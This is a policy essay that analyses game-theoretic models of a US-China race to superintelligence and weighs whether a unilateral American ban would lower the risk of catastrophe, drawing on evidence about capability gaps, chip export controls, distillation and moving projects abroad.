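Katzke and Futerman see two more dangers for the builder. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Better security would not solve this, because a rival that could no longer keep pace by stealing the work would have more reason to attack. Even a successful project would put enormous power in the hands of the few people who controlled the system. They could then ignore Congress and the courts, and the race might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

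A state might therefore prefer that nobody raced, but still race if it expected its rival to. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States is about to build an ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would bring either the same catastrophe or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers those outcomes equally bad will build the system, because 10% is less than 20%.

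The answer changes if the government thinks extinction is much worse than domination. Suppose it counts extinction as three times as bad and expects China to keep control of its system. Building then carries an expected harm of 0.3 (a 10% chance of a harm of 3) and holding back carries 0.2, so the government should hold back. Its judgment of how much worse extinction is than domination therefore matters as much as its estimates of how likely each is.

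Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, a country scores 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* exceeds one in nine. Even unreliable inspections could therefore give each side enough confidence to hold back. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3, each country would need to think the other was more likely than not to hold back.

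A country that is sure its rival will race scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so the trust dilemma is a good argument for a treaty or a conditional ban, but not for stopping alone. A shorter version of the paper, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), comes closer to recommending a first step. It urges Trump to get China to negotiate by opposing any attempt to develop ASI "at home and abroad".

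### Whether racing is best whatever the rival does

Advocates of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma instead. In that game, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be "extremely unstable" in a tight race, because breaking it would be easy and the prize would be too great.

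The commentator Hunter Ash adds that ASI lacks the threat of retaliation that keeps nuclear weapons unused. A country can build a bomb and keep it in a silo in case it is attacked. But in the campaigners' view, building an ASI is the same as firing it, so a country that had held back could not retaliate after a rival successfully launched one. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

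*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher that quotes both men, replies that how likely doom must be depends on how bad it would be. Suppose both countries are holding back and one considers cheating. If it builds an ASI, it either wins or brings doom on everyone. If doom is as bad as winning is good, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of doom passes 50%, as Ash says. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

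That answers Ash well on mutual restraint, but his argument about stopping alone is stronger. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a country whose rival is determined to race always does better by racing too, unless doom is certain. In the model, the rival's system is just as likely to escape control as the country's own, so holding back gives up the chance of winning without making anyone safer.

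The same thing happens in a model from RAND, an American research organisation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two identical countries that each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI. The winner gains *A*, the other gains a smaller amount, *B*, and both lose *c* if either has accelerated. A country at the baseline pace has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival.

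A country that accelerates against a careful rival gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, mutual caution and a mutual race are both stable. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 30%. The gain is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so two careful countries will stay careful if *c* is above 1.6.

If the rival has already accelerated, the careful country expects 4.4 − *c* and would get 6 − *c* by accelerating too. It gains 1.6 from racing however large *c* is, because *c* is subtracted either way. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they assume one racer brings as much danger as two, and that the game would change if a second racer added to the risk. Much of the argument for a ban in one country depends on whether a second racer does add to the risk.

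They also let the race last for many rounds, with some benefit from ordinary AI in each. Patience is then worthwhile if AGI is far off, but the closer both countries think they are to it, the harder it is to keep them from racing. With the same numbers and *c* at 0.6, accelerating against a careful rival is worth a net 1.0 if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, mutual caution is stable provided that the careful pace yields at least 0.11 more per round than acceleration does. At a 50% chance, it would have to yield at least 1.0 more.

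### The model of Roussel and colleagues

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a state can sometimes do better by pausing even if its rival races. Their paper is a preprint from May that has not been through peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. In their model, a leader and a follower each choose once between pausing and racing. Five quantities determine the result:

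- **The lead, Δ**, combines computing power, research progress and economic size into one number. It is 0 when the countries are level.
- **The winner's advantage, *W***, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of loss of control, *C***, is how bad an uncontrolled ASI would be for both countries, on a scale where a safe win counts as 1.
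- **Uncertainty, σ**, determines how often the country that is behind wins anyway.
- **Safety, *s***, is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control.

A country that loses safely to its rival scores 1 − *W*, so if *W* is 1, defeat scores 0, victory 1 and catastrophe −*C*. A government that considers extinction no worse than defeat has a *C* of 0. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might reason this way, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not let catastrophe count for more than a safe win. Roussel and colleagues do allow this, and their main results depend on it.

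The 15% is a judgement informed by surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite median estimates of about a 5% chance of human extinction, and a poll of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. 15% is reasonable given these figures, but 10% or 20% would be just as reasonable.

When both countries make the same choice, the leader loses with probability P_lose = 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)) and wins with probability P_win = 1 − P_lose. Racing against a country that pauses gives the racer an advantage in speed, *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. With σ = 0.1, *B* is 1.5, which multiplies the racer's odds of winning by about 4.5. From these assumptions, Roussel and colleagues derive the values of *C* at which each country would rather pause:

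| Country | Joins a mutual pause if *C* is at least | Stops alone if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P_lose − 1 | [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P_lose − 1 |
| Follower | [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P_win − 1 | [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P_win − 1 |

The two countries' formulas differ only in the last probability, the chance that the other country would win an even contest. The more likely a country is to lose such a contest, the more it needs the speed from racing, and the worse a catastrophe has to be before it will stop.

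### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds", according to which choices are stable, meaning that neither country could do better by changing its own choice. The ranges of *C* below follow from their formulas when the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1:

| World | Stable outcome | Countries level | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
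| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, follower races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

When the countries are level, each will join a mutual pause if it thinks loss of control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. It will stop while the other races only if it thinks loss of control is at least 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. If both countries' estimates fall between these figures, they are in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, and diplomacy or inspections could determine whether they race.

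A lead of 0.2 gives the leader an 88% chance of winning if both countries race. The leader now stops alone at a *C* of only 1.4, and it joins a mutual pause at any *C* above zero. When the leader stops, the follower has a chance to overtake, so it keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.6 and pauses above that. If the leader kept racing, the follower would stop only at a *C* of about 16.4.

Suppose *C* is 2. If both countries race, the leader scores 0.75 for its chance of a safe win, minus 0.30 for the 15% risk of catastrophe, or 0.45. If the leader pauses and the follower races, the leader still wins safely 62% of the time. The follower wins the other 38% and loses control in 15% of those cases, so the total risk of catastrophe falls to under 6%. The leader then scores 0.62 minus 0.11, or 0.51, so it does better by pausing, even though pausing gives its rival a much better chance of winning.

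Restraint becomes easier if less depends on winning. With the same lead and a *W* of 0.7, the leader stops alone at a *C* of 0.6 and the follower joins it at 2.2. More uncertainty has a similar effect, because a country gains less from cutting corners when luck matters more. If σ is 0.2 and *W* is 1, the leader stops alone at 0.7 and the follower joins it at 1.6.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible at all. In their formulas, however, one of the two countries always wins, so σ measures luck in the race. A state that doubted whether anyone could build ASI would have another reason not to spend heavily on it, and the model leaves that reason out.

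The model also uses *s*, set at 15%, both as the risk a racer accepts and to determine how much speed it gains, so a more dangerous race is automatically a faster one. If *s* were 30%, the level countries would join a mutual pause at a *C* of only 0.6, but would not stop alone until *C* reached 21, up from 8.9. It would be odd for a state to become less willing to stop alone after learning that its methods were twice as dangerous as it thought. A better model would let the risk rise without increasing the speed.

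Governments act on what they believe *C* to be, and Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of it are rising. They cite expert warnings since 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence of concern, but most of it predates the second Trump administration. They also cite the 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked, and he treats AI as a race to be won. Polls of this kind also don't measure *C*, since a person can consider AI a risk to humanity and still think losing to China would be worse.

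### A pause that can still win

The leader in these examples stops alone mainly because it can still win after stopping. A country that "pauses" in the model wins 62% of the time with a lead of 0.2, and 18% of the time when the countries are level. When it wins, it has a safe ASI. Even if both countries pause, one of them eventually gets an ASI. A country that kept a permanent ban would never win. Roussel and colleagues call pausing a moratorium, but it is closer to slow, careful development than to the law that Sanders and Casar propose.

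Changing that one assumption reverses the result. Suppose a country bans ASI, has no chance of winning, and leaves its rival racing with the same 15% risk. The country then scores 0.85 × (1 − *W*) − 0.15*C*. If it raced, it would score that amount plus *P* × *s* × *W*, where *P* is its chance of winning when both countries race. The *C* term is the same in both cases, so racing is better by *P* × *s* × *W* however terrible the catastrophe would be. This is the same reason that *c* made no difference in the RAND model.

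With *P* at 0.88 and *W* at 1, the advantage of racing is 0.75, three quarters of the value of a safe win. When *C* is 2, the leader scores 0.45 by racing, 0.51 by pausing and −0.30 by banning ASI. Roussel and colleagues do not work out the case of a ban, but it follows from their payoff formula. Their threshold of 1.4 for the leader supports slowing down and taking more care, but not a permanent ban that leaves the rival's behaviour unchanged.

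A true ban can still pay if it lowers the total risk, meaning the chance that anyone loses control. The country gives up *P* × *s* × *W* and gains *C* multiplied by the reduction in risk. If the winner takes everything, dividing what it gives up by the reduction in risk gives the *C* above which the ban pays:

| Country's chance of winning if both race | Ban cuts total risk from 15% to 10% | Ban cuts total risk from 15% to 5% |
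|---|---|---|
| 88% (leader) | 15 | 7.5 |
| 50% (level) | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| 12% (follower) | 2 | 1 |

For the leader, these figures are much higher than the 1.4 at which it would pause, but they are not impossibly high. Many people would say that everyone dying is more than 15 times as bad as winning is good, and if *W* is 0.7, the 15 falls to about 10. But a government with those views would also need to believe that its own ban would remove a third of the worldwide risk.

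For someone who thinks extinction is far worse than defeat, even a small reduction in risk justifies a ban. If *C* is 100, the leader's ban is worthwhile if it cuts the total risk by at least 0.75 percentage points, from 15% to 14.25%. By the same reasoning, a ban that raised the risk by that much would be a terrible mistake. The people most worried about extinction therefore have the most reason to ask whether a ban would reduce the danger or only shift it to the other country, and they can largely ignore the value of the prize.

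### How a ban in one country could lower the total risk

A rival that no longer feared losing might take more care. In the model, its safety would then rise above 0.85 once the other country had left the race, and would need to reach 0.90 to cut the total risk to 10%. This is plausible if Chinese developers cut corners because they fear losing to the United States, but less so if they are competing mainly with each other. A rival that had relied on the leader's published work and models might also be forced to slow down, and might use the extra time to make its system safer.

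Another possibility is that each ASI project adds its own risk. Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends with the first ASI, so only the winner's system can escape control, but they admit that the loser might carry on and build a second one. Suppose both countries eventually build an ASI, each has a separate 15% chance of losing control, and either failure would ruin both countries. The chance of at least one failure is then about 28% if both race and 15% if one country bans ASI. For a leader with an 88% chance of winning, a ban is worthwhile once *C* exceeds about 5, even though it doesn't change what the rival does.

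This is the mathematical form of the argument that the danger arises at home. In a comment under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the philosophy teacher similarly concedes that refraining can be each side's best choice, whatever the other does, if a loser's system can also cause doom. The objection is that the first controlled ASI might stop anyone from building another. The second risk would then never arise, and a country that banned ASI would have given up its chance to be the one to prevent it.

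A ban would also raise the total risk if the country still racing were more careless than the one that stopped, and in the model no value of *C* could then justify the ban. American advocates of racing often assume that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. They rarely offer evidence for this, and the summer's incidents at American companies weaken their case.

Roussel and colleagues expect that more countries in the race would shrink the range in which a pause is rational. A ban that removed one of five racers would presumably do less for safety than one that removed one of two. In their model, each state is also a single decision-maker, but a president facing an election in two years may care more about a visible defeat by China than about a catastrophe that might happen after he leaves office.

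### What a lead is worth

Anthropic applied similar reasoning to itself in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version dropped a 2023 promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company well ahead can stop for a few months and still be first, but one level with its rivals will probably fall behind.

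In the model, too, a lead makes a country more willing to stop alone. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 stops at a *C* of 1.4, and a country with no lead only at 8.9. But a country with no lead still stops if it thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough. A company that will not pause without a lead, however dangerous its next system looks, is acting as if *C* could never be that high, or as if its own pause would do nothing to reduce the danger. Anthropic could defend the second view if its competitors are less careful. It has also slowed down since dropping the promise, by postponing its next training run in November.

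Aschenbrenner wants the United States to race partly so that it can build a lead large enough to let it slow down and work on safety when the danger is greatest. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes both that China would not attack first and that the US government would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign of such a choice from the Trump administration. The United States would also have to recognise when to stop, which may be difficult if AI systems are improving one another within weeks.

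A country that is ahead loses little by pausing, because it can resume. In the model each country chooses only once, but a real government could halt training, watch its rival and start again before losing first place. A conditional pause on training would work this way for as long as the lead allowed.

A permanent ban reverses the effect of a lead, because the country most likely to win gives up the most. The leader in the example needs a *C* of 15 to accept a ban that cuts the total risk to 10%, while the follower needs only 2. Britain, which has very little chance of building ASI first, would give up almost nothing in this calculation, but its ban might barely reduce the total risk. The United States would give up far more by adopting the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar want, and its leaders would need better evidence that other countries would slow down or take more care as a result.

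## What China and other developers would do if the United States stopped

In the two-country models, a permanent American ban is worthwhile only if it makes other developers slower or more careful. Critics expect it to do neither, because Chinese companies would carry on and soon take the lead. Those companies build the best models outside the United States, but they rely heavily on American chips and learn much from American models, so they might not keep their present pace without American companies ahead of them.

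### How far ahead American developers are

Researchers usually measure the American lead by how long ago an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now. By this measure, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

In May 2026, Epoch AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use but not download. The best open models had been about four months behind since January. Most of them are Chinese, but Alibaba and other Chinese companies keep some models closed, so this is only a rough estimate of the gap between China and the United States.

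The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December, and about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model from February. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on long attacks against a simulated company network. In most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. But it may have stopped narrowing, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model six to seven months behind in October.

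| Tester and date | What they compared | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models | General | 7 on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and best closed models | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and older American models | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and older American models | Cyber | 4 |
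| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

A Chinese model can be close to the frontier in one field and far behind in another. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, did very well on general benchmarks but less well on tests of cyberattack ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control of its target in a set of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi thought the model was at least four months behind overall and probably six.

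Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 says the gap between the US and China has "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. But a small difference in scores can take months to make up. Epoch AI found a four-month gap between open and closed models, equal to 8 points on its index of general ability, and found that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. At that pace, a follower 8 points behind would need about seven months to reach the leader's current level.

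scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, accordingly distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The forward-looking gap matters more for a ban, because a leader that stops gives its follower a fixed distance to cover.

The American lead may be longer than these tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half. American companies also withhold some of their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos in the spring, though Chinese companies could be doing the same. Six to eight months is a fair estimate for released models, and Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is plausible if unreleased models are included.

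### China's supply of chips

American developers lead partly because they have far more computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. The measured lead is shorter, so Chinese developers are presumably making up some of the difference in other ways.

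The United States has restricted sales of its most powerful chips to China since October 2022, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek*. Chinese companies have got round the rules by smuggling chips and renting computing power abroad. Alexander cites a projection that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips.

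On 16 November, the Trump administration moved to curb the renting. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that American chipmakers now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and that Beijing has threatened countermeasures. The same week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

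A ban could make these export controls harder to keep. American AI companies are the chipmakers' best customers, and they would need fewer chips if they stopped training frontier models. Nvidia already lobbies for permission to sell advanced chips to China, according to Alexander, and would have more reason to if it lost business at home. If Congress loosened the controls in response, Chinese developers could get more computing power than they would have without the ban.

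### What followers gain from the leader

A follower saves time and money by knowing what works. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI notes that several other developers had their own within months, some using much less computation. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Without a leader to follow, Chinese developers would have to use more of their scarce chips on ideas that fail.

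Followers can also use distillation, which means sending a leading model huge numbers of questions and training their own model to produce similar answers. Epoch AI estimates that this might cut the computation a follower needs several-fold. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have collected as much as 100 billion tokens (words and word fragments), and about 4 billion can be enough to pass on much of a model's reasoning ability.

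The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, makes a similar charge about Kimi K3 and also alleges that Moonshot AI had access to restricted Nvidia chips. These accusations come from a competitor and a rival government, but they fit Kimi K3's uneven results, since a model trained mostly on answers about general knowledge and programming would learn less about hacking.

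Most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so Chinese developers contribute as much to open-weight AI as they take from it. American companies can download those models and read the papers that describe them. Epoch AI doubts that copying and distillation together could make up for having a tenth of the computing power. It notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy everything. A company that runs its own experiments can also keep making progress without a leader to copy, though probably more slowly.

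A US ban could lead some AI researchers to move to China. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay there. If Congress outlawed their work, some would return to China with knowledge of their employers' unpublished methods.

A US ban would help Chinese developers at first. They could keep training on the answers of the best existing American model until they matched it, and they might hire researchers from California. After that, the ban would hold them back because they would have no better American model to copy.

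### Whether China would carry on

In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to superintelligence in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. He described AGI as only the starting point. The company had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

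The Chinese state has emphasized using AI more than building a superintelligence. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for the use of AI devices and agents to exceed 90% by 2030. Alexander describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts that its models will be a year or two behind and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. He thinks Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence, because the delay would alarm them if they did. This strategy depends on another country leading, so if the United States stopped, Beijing would have to decide whether to pay for developing the most advanced models itself. Epoch AI sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that China is becoming more interested in AGI.

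Chinese companies could also win customers. By July, Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the newest Chinese models can do many of the tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for. If American companies could sell only their existing models, a Chinese company would need just a modest improvement to offer the world's best AI.

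China might even give its AI away. In July, Xi urged other countries to use open-source AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). If Chinese companies took the lead and kept publishing their models, anyone could download the most capable system, and nobody could withdraw it. However, Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, and a company with the best model would have more to gain from charging for it.

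Beijing could stop its companies. In November 2020 it halted what would have been the largest stock market launch in history, that of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group. Since 2023 it has required a security assessment before many AI services open to the public. Those rules exempt research not offered to the public, so they would not prevent an internal superintelligence project. But the Communist Party has at least as much to fear from a machine it cannot control as any government does.

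Xi's recent statements are encouraging but vague. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the two leaders also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither the statement nor the agreement would stop anyone from building a superintelligence they thought they could control.

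The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a dialogue. In September they added a channel for warning each other about incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* says the agenda could include AI agents that nobody can control. In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

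Even the warning channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he would not allow anything to "control or stifle" AI, so China has no American restraint to match.

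An American ban would change that, though Chinese officials might not trust it. When the two countries first held formal talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said Beijing naturally views any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". A law that stopped American companies first would be hard to dismiss as a trap. But Sanders and Casar would combine it with export controls, which Beijing regards as an attempt to hold China back.

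Chinese companies would probably continue for at least a year or two. Nothing Xi has said commits him to stopping them, and they would have more to gain once their American rivals had stopped. He might impose limits later, perhaps after a serious accident in China.

### How long a ban would delay superintelligence

Even if China carried on, a US ban could delay the first superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States stops completely when its developers are 36 months from building one and six months ahead of their Chinese rivals. If the Chinese developers keep up the pace the Americans would have kept, they need six months to reach the point where the Americans stopped and another 36 to finish. They finish after 42 months, six months later than the Americans would have.

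Now suppose Chinese developers slow to half the pace the Americans would have kept once they have caught up, because they have nobody left to copy. The last 36 months of work take them 72, and they arrive after 78, so the ban causes a delay of 42 months. For other paces, the delay in this example is 6 + 36 × (1/*r* − 1) months, where *r* is the Chinese pace after catching up, as a fraction of the pace the Americans would have kept.

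| Chinese pace after catching up | First superintelligence arrives after | Delay from the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 25% faster | About 35 months | None (about 1 month sooner) |
| The same | 42 months | 6 months |
| A quarter slower | 54 months | 18 months |
| Half as fast | 78 months | 42 months |

The whole delay would disappear if the Chinese developers became 20% faster, which might happen if they gained American staff, customers and chips. But they have kept pace so far with much less computing power and with the leader's work to learn from, so some slowdown seems more likely than none. Chip controls would make the slowdown larger.

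The delay also depends on how far away superintelligence is. If American developers were only 12 months away, the ban would delay it by six months with a follower moving at the same pace and by 18 months with one moving at half the pace. A slower pace holds a follower back less when it has less far to go. A ban therefore delays superintelligence the most if Congress passes it early, when the danger is hardest to prove.

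What people do with the delay also matters. Negotiators took almost three years to turn the British draft of 1969 into the Biological Weapons Convention. A negotiation of that length would fit into a delay of 42 months but not into one of six months. Safety researchers could keep studying existing models and publish their findings for Chinese developers to use. But once the most capable systems were in Chinese laboratories, these researchers would lose access to the systems on which they would most need to test their methods.

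Defenders against hackers would also lose their head start within months if American development stopped. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download equally capable ones. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

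### Moving the work to allied or Gulf countries

American companies could also try to continue this work abroad, and a criminal ban would give them more reason to leave than stem cell scientists had. scaling01 writes that Europe has the money and talent to compete but has shown little serious interest. The Gulf states have plenty of energy and capital and are eager for the work. In May 2025, OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi.

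Chips are the main obstacle to moving a banned project abroad. American companies design most of the advanced ones, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them. The United States claims authority even over chips made abroad with American technology, so it could refuse to license shipments to any country that hosted a banned project. However, the November rule exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, because it is aimed at Chinese customers. Under a ban, Congress would have to end that exemption, or an American developer could ship chips to its own data centre in Malaysia and train there.

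The United States could not recall chips already abroad. A country that had bought several hundred thousand of them before the ban could keep using them for years. The chips would fall behind newer ones, and their owners would need spare parts and technical support, but these problems would be more likely to slow a project than stop it.

Congress could also restrict what Americans do abroad. In October 2022 the government barred American citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and some left their jobs there almost at once. Under a similar rule for superintelligence, American engineers working on it in Abu Dhabi could be prosecuted when they came home. The rule would have much less effect on the many researchers in American laboratories who are citizens of other countries.

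Allied governments that accepted a laboratory would gain jobs and influence over a powerful technology, but they would also take on the danger that the United States had just outlawed, and they might lose American chips and goodwill. Most would probably refuse a project that openly aimed at superintelligence, but they would find it much harder to refuse one that claimed to be building ordinary AI.

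### Pressure on other countries

The export controls in the American bill would work better if allies joined them. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and Japan supplies other essential equipment. The Dutch and Japanese governments might be more willing to cooperate if the United States had stopped its own companies from building superintelligence, because they could not suspect it of protecting an American monopoly.

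Allied bans would also leave developers fewer places to move to. If Britain passed Sobel's bill and France and the Gulf states passed similar laws, China would be the only country both able and legally free to build superintelligence. The governments passing bans could make them conditional on one another, so that none had to act alone. A bloc like that would have more bargaining power with Beijing than the United States alone, but it would also look more like an encirclement. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the French news agency AFP that the talks on AI would go better if the two sides discussed chip exports separately.

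A much riskier proposal is to threaten sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that a state which tried to dominate the world with superintelligence would provoke its rivals to disable the project. The rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, they could attack the power supply, and finally the data centre. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argued that fear of sabotage could deter every country from seeking such dominance.

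An American ban would make the threat more principled, since the United States would be forbidding others only what it had forbidden itself. But deterrence would be less mutual, because China could not retaliate against an American superintelligence project if none existed. It would have to choose another target, such as the American electricity grid. An American attack meant to stop a training run could then lead to a wider conflict between two nuclear powers.

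Both sides could easily misjudge the situation. Governments have not agreed on how much training is too much, or how to recognise it from outside, whereas in a nuclear crisis each knows what the other must not do. Many of the data centres that train models also serve banks and hospitals, and Chinese officials might take an attack on them for the start of a war. They might also mistake a real loss of control for American sabotage, and retaliate instead of asking for help. The new incident channel could help prevent that mistake, but American assurances sent through it would be much less convincing if the United States had announced that it was ready to sabotage Chinese laboratories.

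### Whether it matters who builds it

Amodei makes the best case for staying ahead in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of January 2026. He argues that if companies in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He fears that their governments could use powerful AI for surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons, and so make their rule permanent. He would deny China advanced chips and use the time gained to develop AI more carefully. A ban would hurt his company, but the argument does not depend on his motives. If a superintelligence can be controlled, a Chinese one could leave the rest of the world unable to resist.

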